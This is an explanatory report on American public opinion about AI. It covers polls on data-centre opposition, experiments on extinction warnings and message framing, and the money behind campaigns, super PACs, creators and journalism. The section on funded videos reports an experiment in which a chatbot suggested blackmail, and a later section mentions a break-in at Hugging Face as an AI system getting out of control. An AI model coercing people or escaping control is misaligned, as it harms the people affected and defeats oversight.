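Some people oppose data centres even though they have none nearby. "What they oppose is AI," Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch told Bove. Seb Wride of the polling firm Public First similarly says in Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) that the opposition reflects growing concern about AI in general. If they are right, disputes over new data centres are also a way for people to express their views on AI.

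The best evidence for this view is that living near a data centre makes little difference to what people think of them. Pew Research Center found that about 38% of Americans live within five miles of one, and that people who live near one hold much the same opinions as everyone else. In a survey of 6,872 voters by the advisory firm Milltown Partners, only 8% were sure they lived near a data centre, so many people apparently have one nearby without realising it. (Bove also gives 8% as the share of opponents who live near one, which is a different claim.) Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, told WHYY that people far from proposed sites oppose data centres as much as people near them do. Redmond Channel Partner (2026) reports another survey, in which attitudes to AI and large technology companies predicted opposition better than distance did.

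However, living near a dispute over a data centre may affect people's opinions more than living near a data centre itself. In a poll by the campaign group Climate Power (2026), voters nationwide viewed data centres favourably by 39% to 35%, but rural voters in counties where people were fighting over a project viewed them unfavourably by 46% to 34%.

Researchers at the University of Virginia ran an experiment on the question, randomly assigning people to evaluate a data centre, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people weighed the pros and cons of the other three facilities, but that those who evaluated a data centre were judging the whole AI industry. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the Harvard survey, concluded nearly the opposite, that Americans judge data centres as they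 judge other big industrial projects. The two teams used different methods, and opinion may have changed between the Harvard survey in November 2025 and the start of the Virginia studies the following June.

When pollsters ask opponents of data centres for their reasons, most give local or environmental ones. In Gallup's open question, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and about a fifth each mentioned quality of life and economic costs. Concern about AI came up mostly among the rest. When Public First made people choose between considerations, they focused on resources and costs, according to slides by Public First and ITIF (2026). ITIF is a think tank that favours building data centres. People who dislike AI may still cite water, because a planning board can act on a complaint about water.

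The Annenberg survey is harder to reconcile with Vila's view. Among people who used AI many times a month or almost daily, 29% expected it to affect the country badly, compared with 54% of people who never used it. If opposition to data centres were mainly a judgement on AI, heavy users should have opposed them much less than non-users, but 60% of heavy users opposed them, compared with 64% of non-users. Change Research also found that mentioning AI in the question made almost no difference to local opposition, though by April 2026 many respondents probably knew what data centres were for.

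Distrust of the companies would explain more of these results than fear of the technology would. In the Milltown survey, 59% complained that the gains from AI would go mainly to corporations. Someone who believes that can use a chatbot every day and still vote against a nearby data center.

### Fear of a bubble

AI spending could also worry the public through the stock market. If investors decide that data centres will never earn back their cost, shares in AI companies will fall, and pensions that hold those shares will lose value.

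The fear of a crash had little to do with the opposition to data centres. None of the main reasons that Gallup's respondents gave concerned share prices, and those who complained about corporate gains assumed that there would be gains. The fear of a crash also doesn't fit easily with fear of extinction, since people who expect AI to disappoint have less reason to think it will overpower humanity. Someone could still hold both fears, because a crash might only delay dangerous AI by some years.

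To compare the timing of public interest in an "AI bubble" and in extinction from AI, researchers would need weekly counts of searches and news stories about each. They would have to measure each count as a share of all searches or stories about AI, because otherwise any big product launch would raise both. The autumn of 2026 would be a good period to examine because Coxon's warning came in September and, according to an EconoTimes headline, technology shares in the S&P 500 index fell by 6.8% in October. If interest in a bubble rose in October while interest in extinction fell, the two would appear to compete for attention.

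### Whether data centres prepared people for the warnings

Lichtenberg suggests that the backlash against data centres made people more receptive to warnings about extinction. If so, it could have done this in at least two ways. People who felt that a technology company had misled their town about water may have been more willing to believe that such companies were also risking everyone's lives. The backlash also created hundreds of local groups that had mailing lists and experience of public meetings, and these groups could spread a warning quickly.

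The order of events is compatible with this, but unprompted awareness of the danger had already risen in early 2023, long before data centres became a national issue. It rose again during 2025 and 2026, along with opposition to data centres. Heavier news coverage of AI could have caused both increases without either causing the other.

Under-30s and Democrats are more opposed to local data centres and more negative about AI than older people and Republicans are. But this overlap between groups doesn't show that the same individuals hold both views.

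The Annenberg surveys come closest to testing Lichtenberg's argument, and they count against a strong version of it. Between the first survey, in February–March 2026, and the second, in June–July, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 percentage points. The share expecting AI to harm the country over the next ten years was 42% in the first survey and 39% in the second, a difference within the margin of error. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about two thirds. If anger about data centres were turning people against AI, some sign of it should have appeared in those months. However, Annenberg didn't ask about extinction, and people may become readier to believe a future warning without changing their general opinion of AI.

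The Public First survey calls the depth of opposition to data centres a "uniquely American phenomenon at the moment", and found strong support for them in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Indonesia. Worry about AI has also risen in Britain and Australia. If those countries lack a comparable backlash against data centres, something else must have caused the worry there.

Local concerns could instead draw attention away from whether companies should develop superintelligence. A zoning board can reject a building because of noise but can't decide that larger question, so campaigners have good reason to leave extinction out of their speeches. Companies can also settle local complaints. OpenAI and Microsoft have promised to cover the electricity costs of their data centres, and Nvidia, Amazon and Google have announced ways to use less water. Making data centres pay their full electricity costs was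 among the most popular policies in the Public First survey. If opposition falls where companies keep such promises, it was mostly about local concerns, and the audience for warnings about AI may shrink with it.

So far, attention to data centres hasn't stopped people from thinking about extinction, since more people named it as a danger in August 2026 than in December 2025. Data centres are more likely to crowd out the issue in legislatures, where time is short. A state senator who has voted to make data centres pay for their own power can tell voters that she has acted on AI, even though the law does nothing to help people keep control of AI.

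## Which messages change what people think

Campaigners against local data centres mostly talk about water, noise and electricity bills because they assume these will persuade more people than human extinction would. Researchers have tested such assumptions by giving people different texts and comparing their answers. Warnings about extinction make readers rate the danger higher, at least for a few minutes. But when researchers asked Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them act, messages about jobs ranked first and those about extinction ranked last.

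### Reading a warning

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory showed 350 Americans one of seven news items about the dangers of AI, 50 people per item. Before and after seeing the item, participants named three likely causes of human extinction, estimated how likely AI was to cause it, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. The Observatory counted an item as raising someone's awareness if that person named AI for the first time or moved it up the list.

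By that measure, a piece from *The Economist* on stopping AI from "going rogue" raised awareness in 52% of its audience, and two items from Fox News did so in about 30%. The average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, with the largest rise after an essay in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade more. Over 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC or *Time*, compared with an average of 58% for Fox News. But the items also differed in content. One of the Fox items showed the White House responding to concerns about AI, while on CNN the computer scientist Stuart Russell explained why experiments should stop. Showing everyone the same article under different logos would separate the effect of the outlet from that of the content. The 52% also has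 a margin of error of about 14 points, since each item had 50 participants.

A more basic problem is that no group read about a different topic. People who have just read an article on AI and extinction are likely to write "AI" when asked about extinction, if only because it is on their minds.

Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford, used a control group in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. Three other groups each read a different article about AI risk: one described only the dangers, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The article that described only the dangers raised perceived risk the most, with 9% of its readers rating existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. Support for a six-month pause in AI development was also highest among its readers.

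Readers found the frightening article less credible, however. The hopeful one won at least as much support for a federal AI regulator, partly because its readers were more inclined to think that regulation would work. The differences in support between the three articles were small enough to be chance. Johanna calls the study "highly imperfect". It used only one article for each emotion, so some other feature of the articles could have produced the results.

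A more recent experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), included 97 people who read excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risk and passed a comprehension test. Afterwards, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. Surprisingly, their answers about humans losing control of AI showed no clear change, but the questions on this subject differed before and after the reading, which makes a real change harder to detect.

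Another 718 people read neutral texts, some of which described AI in human terms, for example as systems that "think" and make decisions. This wording made little or no difference to their opinions. A text's claims about AI seem to matter more than whether it makes AI sound like a person.

### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Critics have long objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If they are right, warnings that persuade people of the risk of extinction would make them care less about present harms.

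*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. A control group saw no headlines. Each of the other groups saw five headlines with short introductions, about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups.

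Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each of a set of catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The catastrophic headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The distraction claim, however, concerns their effect on ratings of present harms.

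| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of catastrophic headlines | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

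The last column adjusts for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would pass the usual test by chance even if the headlines had no effect. Distraction would produce negative effects, but six of the seven effects are positive, and the one negative effect did not recur in the larger June experiment. Participants in every group still rated present harms as more likely than catastrophic ones.

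Participants rated the impact of catastrophic risks about the same as that of present harms, even though human extinction would be worse than any job loss. Perhaps they rated everything near the top of the scale, or did not really picture extinction. Either way, the impact ratings are a weak measure of what people would do about a danger.

The experiments are strong evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make individuals indifferent to bias or misinformation. They are weaker evidence about people who follow the subject for years. Participants also rated each danger on its own scale, so they could call them all serious, and concern about one can't easily reduce concern about another. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings, which do force a choice, in the first two experiments, but their published test of the distraction claim uses the ratings. Hoes is more careful than the paper's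 title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of present ones.

A person can worry about both deepfakes and extinction, but a parliamentary committee with time for one more hearing has to choose one subject. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords raised this concern, saying that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers. The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

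To show that talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms, a critic would have to establish that those harms lost attention and that the talk was the cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the causal claim in at least one common complaint, that warnings feed hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development then made people more worried. The paper accepts that technology executives could divert attention by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves.

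There is little sign that talk of extinction has crowded out other harms in the press, since those harms got far more coverage in the 27-country count of news articles. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has publicly said he was wrong about such talk being a distraction. He thinks the groups campaigning on safety and on ethics have often benefited from each other's work. To find out whether funders and legislatures have been distracted, someone would have to count grants and hearings on each subject before and after 2023.

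### Jobs, children and extinction

Caring about a danger doesn't necessarily make people act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI. They accept that AI could cause extinction and want policies to prevent it, so they had no obvious reason to hope that messages about extinction would do badly.

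Researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them in a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. This method, called maximum difference scaling, avoids a common problem with ratings, where people tend to give everything a high score.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Messages about inequality, mental health and extinction did worse, with extinction last overall. Extinction ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

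The method measures how willing people say they are to act on one message compared with the others, not what they believe or how concerned they are. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone might still choose a message about jobs, because a petition about jobs seems more likely to achieve something. The ranking also doesn't show how effective any of the 18 messages is, since there would be a first and last place even if all of them were effective or none were.

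Each theme was tested with only three messages, so a single message could change its average considerably. One sentence about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt reality lowered the mental-health average, which would otherwise have been about zero. Different sentences about extinction might likewise have scored better. The survey also did not ask anyone to sign a real petition. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely thought of them as a matter for political action, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. That is a serious problem for a message meant to get people to act politically.

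### Why extinction might be a poor message

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological reasons for the result. They acknowledge that these come from research on other subjects and that they have not tested them on AI.

Warnings about extinction may fail to persuade people partly because people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people defend their existing view of the world and minimise or reject the message. If so, people would notice a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" but soon dismiss it.

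This reason explains less than it seems to. Weapons of mass destruction also kill people, yet messages about them did better than messages about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves attribute part of the public's concern for children to news about teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots. In Johanna's experiment, people who read the frightening article were a third as likely as the control group to rate the risk "extremely low", whereas the theory predicts that more of them would dismiss the danger. Readers also found the article less credible, which fits the theory, but they may have just thought it exaggerated.

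Trippenbach and colleagues also point out that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and about 4,000-fold in four years. Someone who projects the first year's increase in a straight line would expect only about thirtyfold growth over those four years. This plausibly makes it harder for people to believe that today's chatbots could lead to superintelligence within a few years. But predictions of mass unemployment also depend on rapid progress, and the jobs messages did best.

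The remaining explanation, that people respond more to information they can connect with their own lives, fits the ranking best. A parent can imagine a daughter confiding in a chatbot, but most people know of AI takeovers only from films.

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (*The As-If Machine*, 2026) tested whether a personal story can make a distant risk feel closer, though they did not study AI risk. Participants gave some details about their lives and then used an AI system to help them write a story in which a disaster affected them personally. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about cuts to science funding that delayed an appointment with a medical specialist by 14 months. In the other, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. Comparison groups read an expert's story on the same subject or wrote about something unrelated.

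In both experiments, participants who wrote about themselves felt closer to the risk than those who read the expert's story, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The average writer felt closer to it than about 64% of the readers. The effect on policy support was less consistent. Compared with reading, writing raised support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding by only 0.16. An attack on satellites is more like an AI catastrophe than a funding cut is, since few people have thought about satellite attacks or AI catastrophes. Still, the results show that people can feel close to a risk without changing their minds about what to do.

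### A book talk at Harvard

The largest shifts in belief about extinction might come from an hour of argument rather than a headline. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes discussing objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions from the audience.

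Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average by about six points. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

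| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject. The figure for experts means little, because it comes from two people out of ten who lowered their estimates. But newcomers clearly changed their estimates more than people who knew the arguments. Ashkinaze and colleagues similarly found that participants who knew little about science funding or satellite security tended to change their views more. If this pattern also holds for the general public, a warning about AI will change fewer minds as more people become familiar with it.

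The audience was very different from the public. They had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book with an alarming title, and before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Their median estimate was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, though only the audience's question assumed that companies would go unimpeded.

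About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who took the first survey did not take the second. If the unconvinced were more likely to leave without answering, the reported average change is too high. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just learned a lot may have underestimated how much they knew before. They acknowledge that the attendees chose to come and may have felt social pressure to agree with the speaker, who also co-wrote the study. Their survey shows that a sympathetic audience can become more worried in an hour, but it does not show whether a sceptical audience would.

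### After the summer of 2026

Trippenbach and colleagues argued in November 2025 that people struggle to believe in an AI takeover because it has no precedent. Eight months later, the break-in at Hugging Face gave campaigners a small but real example of an AI system getting out of control.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers some evidence that the example helped. Engagious ran focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In the late July script, the reason given to worry about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the three men with the story of the break-in. Most participants had never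 heard of it and many were horrified, and a catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to them.

This is a useful lead but weak evidence. Engagious was looking for a persuasive case for regulation, and it doesn't report the number of participants or their dial scores. It removed the messengers and added the example at the same time, so the August result can't show which change mattered more. It also changed other parts of the script, for instance by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction.

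In the July groups, participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Someone who wants AI companies to report dangerous incidents may therefore not need to convince the public first that AI could cause extinction.

Most of the August participants did not know about the break-in, which also limits how much it can have contributed to the rise in unprompted awareness that summer. It could still account for part of the increase that the Existential Risk Observatory found, since the story would have had to reach only a minority of people to do so.

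Nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 message test since the summer. Messages about jobs would probably still do better than messages about extinction, because in the ABC News poll of October 2026 about twice as many people saw a high risk of widespread job losses as saw a high risk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues expected people to notice blunt warnings of death and then dismiss them. Jacob Coxon's post, which was such a warning, attracted enormous attention, and Reuters/Ipsos measured a small change in opinion of AI after the September warnings. Both results are compatible with what Trippenbach and colleagues expected.

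A repeat should use the same 18 messages and the same question, and add a message about extinction that mentions the break-in. If only the new message did well, the old extinction messages probably failed because they lacked an example. If the old ones also rose in the ranking, the public may have become more receptive to them, or people may have grown tired of hearing about jobs. The scores are relative, so the ranking alone couldn't show which explanation was right.

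A more convincing study would give each person one message at random, offer everyone a real petition and count the signatures. If 10% signed after one message and 15% after another, researchers would need about 680 people per message for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study would also ask separately about belief and concern, since a message can raise both without leading anyone to sign, and it would question the same people again a month later. The Observatory measured only short-term effects, Hou and colleagues tested their readers in a single session, and the Harvard audience answered on the same evening, so it isn't known how much of these changes lasted.

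## Who tries to steer attention, and the charge that alarm is marketing

Researchers don't yet know how long persuasive messages about AI influence people, but many organisations pay to spread them. Two rival political networks spent at least $117 million on the 2026 midterm elections, according to the totals in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Groups that fear AI could cause human extinction sponsor videos and brief legislators, while investors who want light regulation pay for adverts. Some critics argue that warnings about AI's dangers are themselves advertising for the AI industry.

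### Campaign groups

The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, spent $46.2 million in 2025, according to its *Financial Statements*. It gave $26.7 million of this to other charities and spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications. One donor provided 99% of its revenue. This must have been the Lightcone Foundation, which gave $45.2 million and has the institute's executive director on its board. The institute says it did little fundraising that year and made up the difference from funds that function as an endowment. The foundation presumably holds these funds.

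In February 2026 the institute launched an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human. Hardin (2026) reported in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that it would start in five states and could cost $8 million. In North Carolina, one of the five, the institute spent $1.2 million on television, streaming and online adverts, according to Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026). The institute used the adverts to ask for "commonsense safety standards", and the campaign appealed to people's relationships, values and work. That choice is sensible if extinction is the weakest message, but viewers may not learn what worries the institute most.

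The institute also announced a coalition of left-wing, right-wing and religious groups. The coalition's demands include compulsory labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for technology executives whose products cause serious harm, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Steve Bannon, on the right, and Bernie Sanders, on the left, both endorsed its declaration. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) points out that such allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

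ControlAI, a British nonprofit, concentrates on legislators. Its staff contact them without an introduction, explain the argument about extinction and ask them to recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. Andrea (2026) reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that fewer than 15 people had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, and that about half of those they brief in Britain go on to support the campaign. Legislators who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the subject than those who don't, and they risk little by signing a statement. Andrea also counts more than 160,000 messages from constituents to lawmakers, sent by about 30,000 people, or roughly five each.

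*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, as leading the effort in London. ControlAI also drafted a bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law.

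A more favourable assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and recommends it to donors who take extinction seriously. ControlAI's *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* says that $50 million a year would give the group a concrete chance of achieving an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI) within a few years. When somebody posted the plan online as *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a commenter pointed out that, according to a footnote, the probabilities came mostly from "gut feeling".

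PauseAI, a mostly volunteer movement founded in 2023, relies more on street protests.

### Books, films and videos

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) gave the movement an argument and a slogan, and gave opponents something to criticize. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". An online account in the suspect's name had posted about the book, but that doesn't show that the book caused the attack. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about AI risk, had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April 2026, though many people who watch a trailer never see the film.

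Campaigners reach far more people by paying established video makers than by making videos themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 together had just over 8,000 views, while one paid collaboration had 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science programme *SciShow* had 1.8 million. The video makers don't necessarily share their sponsor's views. Hank Green, who created *SciShow*, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

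The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 such projects by then and planned to spend $100,000 a month. In Berkeley, about a dozen creators took part in an eight-week fellowship that required 60% of their output to be about AI's effects on society. Creators whose income depends on views have a strong reason to choose the most frightening detail available. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI risk, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail. He said the video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, after which it reached 10 million views.

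Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to estimate what donors get for their money. Chen works for Manifund, a platform that funds some of these videos. The unit is a "quality-adjusted viewer minute", which they calculate like this:

views × video length × share watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm*

*Qa* measures how important the audience is, with a random sample of humanity set at 1. *Qf* measures how well a minute of the video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, one of the first people to explain AI safety on YouTube. *Qm* measures how much the rater likes the message, from −1 to 1. Good channels delivered 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, which looks excellent compared with the alternatives.

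| What a donor could pay for | Viewer minutes per dollar |
|---|---|
| Promoting existing videos on YouTube | about 8 |
| A Super Bowl advert | about 8 |
| Paying people the average world wage to watch | 10 |
| Robert Miles's videos, without quality weights | about 32 |
| Good AI safety channels, with quality weights | 150–300 |

The figure for Miles is the estimated 31.6 million minutes people have watched divided by an estimated cost of $1 million. His videos still do about four times as well as paid promotion, but the rest of their advantage comes from the weights. Abramovitch rated Miles's audience at 12, largely because people in AI safety named him first and a few said they owed their careers partly to him. People who watched the same videos and then did nothing about AI were much less likely to be asked.

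The other inputs are also uncertain. Where creators supplied no data, the calculation generally assumes that viewers watch a third of each video. In the replies, a creator reported that people watched about 12% of his most popular podcasts. Corrections to the cost and viewing time of one set of short videos raised their score from 18 to 389. Creators have an interest in scoring well, but if an estimate can be wrong by a factor of twenty, donors shouldn't rely on the ranking. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is to make people act. The formula also gives full credit for viewers who already agreed with the video.

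### Political committees and industry adverts

Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours rapid AI development and lighter regulation, started in August 2025. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise unlimited money for election advertising but can't coordinate it with candidates. NOTUS reports that Leading the Future raised $50.3 million that year, including $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The group declared another $25 million for the first quarter of 2026 (Leading the Future, 2026), all of it from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

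At that point the network said it had raised more than $140 million. The two filings add up to only $75 million, so much of the rest was probably pledges or money for affiliated groups. Brockman later withdrew a pledge of a further $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

The opposing network, Public First, wants stricter rules. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the same network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given the nonprofit millions on condition that it doesn't spend the money on elections. But a group whose other costs are covered can put more of its remaining money into campaigns.

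The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, who ran in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and he lost. Over the whole election, Public First said it spent more than $63 million, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, so Public First, the side that warns about AI, seems to have spent slightly more.

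Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes how cryptocurrency committees raise their success rate by supporting people who would have won anyway, and Leading the Future's results should be read with the same caution. According to Sledge, only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. A campaign watchdog told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public hated data centres.

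Industry donors also pay for adverts about AI itself. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reports that Build American AI, a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, doesn't have to name its donors. In August 2026 the group had about $50 million in cash and was starting a campaign supporting data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). It promised that communities would benefit first, and praised the governor of Texas for making data centres pay for the infrastructure they need.

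Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had also spent $500,000 to $600,000 on adverts to build a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" advocates, or about a dollar each. Some of the adverts said only that "Congress must act now", so people who wanted strict regulation could easily have signed up. Transformer adds that Public First Action also chooses its words carefully, claiming to fight "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion.

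IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* relays a WIRED investigation into social media posts for Build American AI that promoted American AI and warned about China. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) objects that viewers weren't told who had paid. The Tech Oversight Project openly campaigns against large technology companies.

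### Who pays for journalists and policy staff

Transformer also has a stake in this dispute. It is a project of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) among the centre's funders. The centre runs a 12-month fellowship for early-career reporters and has placed fellows at Bloomberg, *Time*, The Verge and the *Los Angeles Times*, among others.

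In autumn 2025 one of these fellows reported for NBC News that OpenAI had threatened legal action against nonprofits that criticised it. The Future of Life Institute was one of the groups in the story. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who was paying the reporter, and that NBC then added a disclosure.

Tarbell replied that it never directs coverage and that OpenAI was attacking the reporting instead of answering it. Coefficient Giving said it had no part in editorial decisions. Tarbell also says it selects fellows for their journalism and understanding of AI rather than for "ideological alignment", according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, an article critical of the programme. Tani found that fellows had written critically about Anthropic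 as well as OpenAI, and sometimes favourably about AI. He still thinks editors should hesitate to accept reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view, at a time when few people trust the media.

The replies address the accusation that donors dictate stories. But donors can affect the news without dictating stories, because a newsroom with an extra AI reporter will publish more about AI. Agenda-setting research suggests that coverage influences which issues people think about, so donors may be able to draw public attention to AI just by paying for more coverage of it.

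AI companies also fund journalism. Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025) reports that OpenAI agreed to pay for four local newsrooms at Axios. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) describes a programme, half in grants and half in software credits, whose first recipients included The Philadelphia Inquirer. OpenAI's *Supporting journalism from classrooms to newsrooms* describes this as years of investment in the profession. The Lenfest money pays for AI specialists who work on the newsrooms' business, so it gives the companies less direct influence on AI coverage than a fellowship for AI reporters would. However, an editor who depends on the money may still hesitate to offend them.

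Donors have also paid for policy staff. Tani recalls a 2023 Politico report that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had "effectively created", was funding fellows who worked on AI in the offices of Democratic senators. Critics see this as a way for worried donors to write the law. But a senator's office with no one who understands AI will probably depend on lobbyists to explain it.

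### The charge

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decision-making, thinks AI executives have found a way to avoid regulation. They direct attention to enormous future dangers, in Kayser-Bril's view, so that the harm their products cause today seems small. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) contrasts this with the approach cigarette executives chose in December 1953 at a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Faced with evidence that smoking was harmful, they decided to call for more research, and other industries copied them.

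He writes that when governments discussed AI risk, they used to mean documented problems such as discrimination. Then in March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, executives including Elon Musk called for a moratorium that none of them observed. By September the President of the European Commission was repeating the warning about extinction. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed, and within months, he says, she was pushing to weaken the Act. He thinks the executives probably each saw how well the story worked, and he doesn't claim that they met in secret.

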